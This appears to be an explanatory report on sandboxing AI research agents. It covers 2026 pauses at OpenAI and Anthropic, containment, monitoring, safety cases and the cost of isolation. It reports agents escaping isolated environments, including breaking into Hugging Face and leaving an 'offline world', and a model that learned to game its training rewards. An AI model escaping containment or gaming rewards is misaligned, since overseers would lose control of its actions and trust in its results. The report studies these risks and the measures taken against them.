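*ReproBAIT* (2026) found something similar when agents tried to rebuild published AI tools for biology. Some agents had the full paper, and others had only the abstract. An AI judge looked for technical details that the agents could not have taken from the material they received. It found clear signs of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17. Most of these cases involved a single tool, so how much a model remembers probably varies widely by subject.

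A sandbox mainly withholds information newer than the model's training data. Operators who wanted a model to know less about AI research would have to remove the subject from its training data. That would be difficult, because so much has been written about it, and would also make the model less useful for ordinary programming.

### The price of isolation

AI research normally uses a lot of outside material. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives its agents the same resources as a human researcher, including web search and collections of models, datasets and papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, allows internet access on the grounds that looking things up is essential to research. Without a connection, the agents Rank and colleagues tested in PostTrainBench would have had to write all their training examples themselves.

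Isolation does less harm when a task comes with most of what the agent needs. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep software documentation up to date without internet access. It examines 683 runs on tasks that no agent completed well enough. In 73 of them, the agent tried to reach the network, usually to install a package or run a formatting tool, which wasn't necessary for a correct answer. In only ten of the 683 runs (1.5%), the agent was looking for information that it needed and didn't have.

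There was good reason to keep the benchmark closed, because 26 of 85 runs in an earlier trial with web access had found the published answer online. A closed environment can therefore measure more accurately what an agent can do by itself.

Operators can also copy useful parts of the internet into the sandbox. The Darwin Gödel Machine could install packages from a mirror, and the agents in *OWE-Bench* searched a stored copy of the web. This can save money. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trained a search agent in a local imitation of the web, where it made 73.2 million searches and page requests. Live services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for them. But copies go out of date, and operators have to predict what the agent will need.

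Large clusters are harder to provide in a sealed environment. An agent that helps train a leading model needs thousands of chips and the company's own code and data. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, say that research agents inside AI companies already have the access of a trusted insider. They warn that someone who gained control of such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. In 2026, companies restricted their own agents after incidents in which isolation failed.

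Taking this access away would make the agents much less useful. Claude found the cause of Anthropic's crashing training jobs, for example, by running tests on the company's computers. In a sealed sandbox, it could have read the error messages and listed likely causes, but an engineer would have had to test them.

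## How OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own agents in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents reached outside systems from environments that their operators had tried to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their training and testing and limiting their newest models' internet access. These restrictions are the closest yet to a test of whether limiting an AI's access slows development at a leading company. They delayed some training by weeks, but other work continued, and neither company has published how much progress it lost.

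### Why closing an environment stops the training

Pre-training needs only text, which operators can store on machines with no outside connection. Training an agent with reinforcement learning (RL) requires it to act. To repair the checkout page of an online shop, for example, it might open the code, install a library, start the shop on a test server and try to buy something. A grading program checks whether the purchase went through, and the result is the reward. The agent learns from these attempts, so training stops if operators switch off the tools or close the environment.

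The training environments also depend on other services. OpenAI reduced its models' possible routes to the internet but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said on X that training requires many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026)). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting the data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere.

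### The summer pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

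It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs went ahead.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with critical capabilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

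OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra came out on 3 September (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so any delay would affect those versions rather than the September release.

Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It had resumed both by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside evaluators must now use a sandbox that, by default, can connect only to the model. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or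 a better monitoring system.

In April, before these incidents, Anthropic had begun a longer pause, freezing all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored those only after fixing them. Anthropic also began a wider security effort that month, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopping development of most new product features. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

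### The September pause and the offline web

After the summer incidents, OpenAI replaced live internet access during frontier training with an "offline world", a stored version of the web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. On 20 September a model got outside it, and OpenAI paused frontier training again, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The pause also covered evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

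OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The pause applied to using the models as well as training them, so it probably interrupted some of the models' work on AI research, though less capable models could presumably still help.

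Frontier training has continued without the live internet since then. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need it, and that the restriction will remain until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company did not specify those safeguards. It repeated the policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy in October.

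This suggests that a company can train agents without the live web once it has built a good enough substitute. OpenAI paused training in September to make its environments secure, then resumed it with the live web still unavailable. But OpenAI's staff can add new pages, code and chips whenever the models need them, so we can't infer much from this about a system with no outside help.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model back at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the new model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety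 projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic chose this delay, so the six weeks don't measure the effect of restricting an agent's access.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases. OpenAI regards them as a long-term aim because each new level of AI ability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

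The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in three areas:

- Alignment training: developers should clean up training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating.
- Containment: they should use partly trained versions of a model to look for weaknesses in its sandbox and in any service it might reach.
- Monitoring: a live system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

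The guidelines also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only RL training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

How much the checks slow development depends on when they happen. Checks that run alongside training mainly use computing power, while those that must finish before training continues lengthen each development cycle. In Burtsev's earlier example, an extra gain took at least 23 months to double with a six-month cycle. Adding two weeks to every cycle would raise this minimum to almost 25 months, and adding six weeks would raise it to about 28. These delays would slow the feedback but not end it, provided each cycle still produced the same gain.

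OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow model releases. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before the model reaches customers. The first review matters more for self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor. OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but this alone doesn't show how much the model was contributing to research.

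### How much progress the pauses cost

Outsiders can't compare these months with what would have happened without the restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents around the same time, so neither company is a good comparison for the other. Both also put much more effort into security, which could have slowed other research even if every training run had continued.

OpenAI's two general pauses in frontier RL add up to about 25 days. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, a company that stopped all its research for 25 days would end up with algorithms about 7% less efficient than it would otherwise have had. The pauses probably had a smaller effect, since some research continued. But the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks, and some other work was on hold even longer. In August, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't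 give a figure.

Permanent safeguards could eventually be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (inference is running a model rather than training it). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats this as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is probably too high because the estimate covers only monitored inference.

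Suppose half of a company's computing goes to inference of this kind. Monitoring then adds 10% to the total, so the same chips can do about 9% less of the original work. If progress fell by the same proportion, the company would lose as much progress in five months as it would from a complete two-week stop. The loss could be smaller if people or ideas are the main bottleneck, or if monitoring catches faults that would have ruined a training run.

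METR estimated that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over the year that included its April freeze and summer pauses. The restrictions evidently didn't prevent fast progress, though Anthropic might have gone faster without them. The April freeze may also have made up for some of the delay it caused, since training on broken tasks wastes computing power and can teach a model bad habits. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards.

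OpenAI has released a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). (Perplexity is *e* raised to the validation loss, so the NanoGPT speedrun's target of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27.) The record doesn't settle the question, because the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

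It would be a poor measure of these pauses in particular, because they mainly stopped reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at using tools without making it better at predicting text. A more useful record would show which runs each company postponed, when it had expected them to finish, and how the resulting models performed on tasks with tools.

### Useful time or lost ground

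The companies used the time to fix security problems. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's own systems and in widely used software, and OpenAI repaired them before it resumed training. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Some of this work would have been harder while the affected systems were running.

Outside checks have been less complete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

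Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12–23% of the lead over Chinese developers. Six weeks could be enough for a well-defined repair, but a company that kept adding such delays would soon fall behind rivals that didn't slow down.

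OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules. It says that its pause set it back against competitors, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. According to InfoCom, common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. Adler also questioned whether disconnecting data centres would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. A company has a commercial interest in asking its rivals to accept the same limits, but the problem is real, because its own restrictions do nothing to slow development elsewhere.

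Developers also have to tighten their restrictions as models improve. OpenAI strengthened its environments over the summer, but the September incident still happened, and its own agents then found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with an outside connection. The company has also found that more capable models are harder to monitor. It now reserves substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences. This leaves less for other research, and containing models may take more computing power as their abilities grow.
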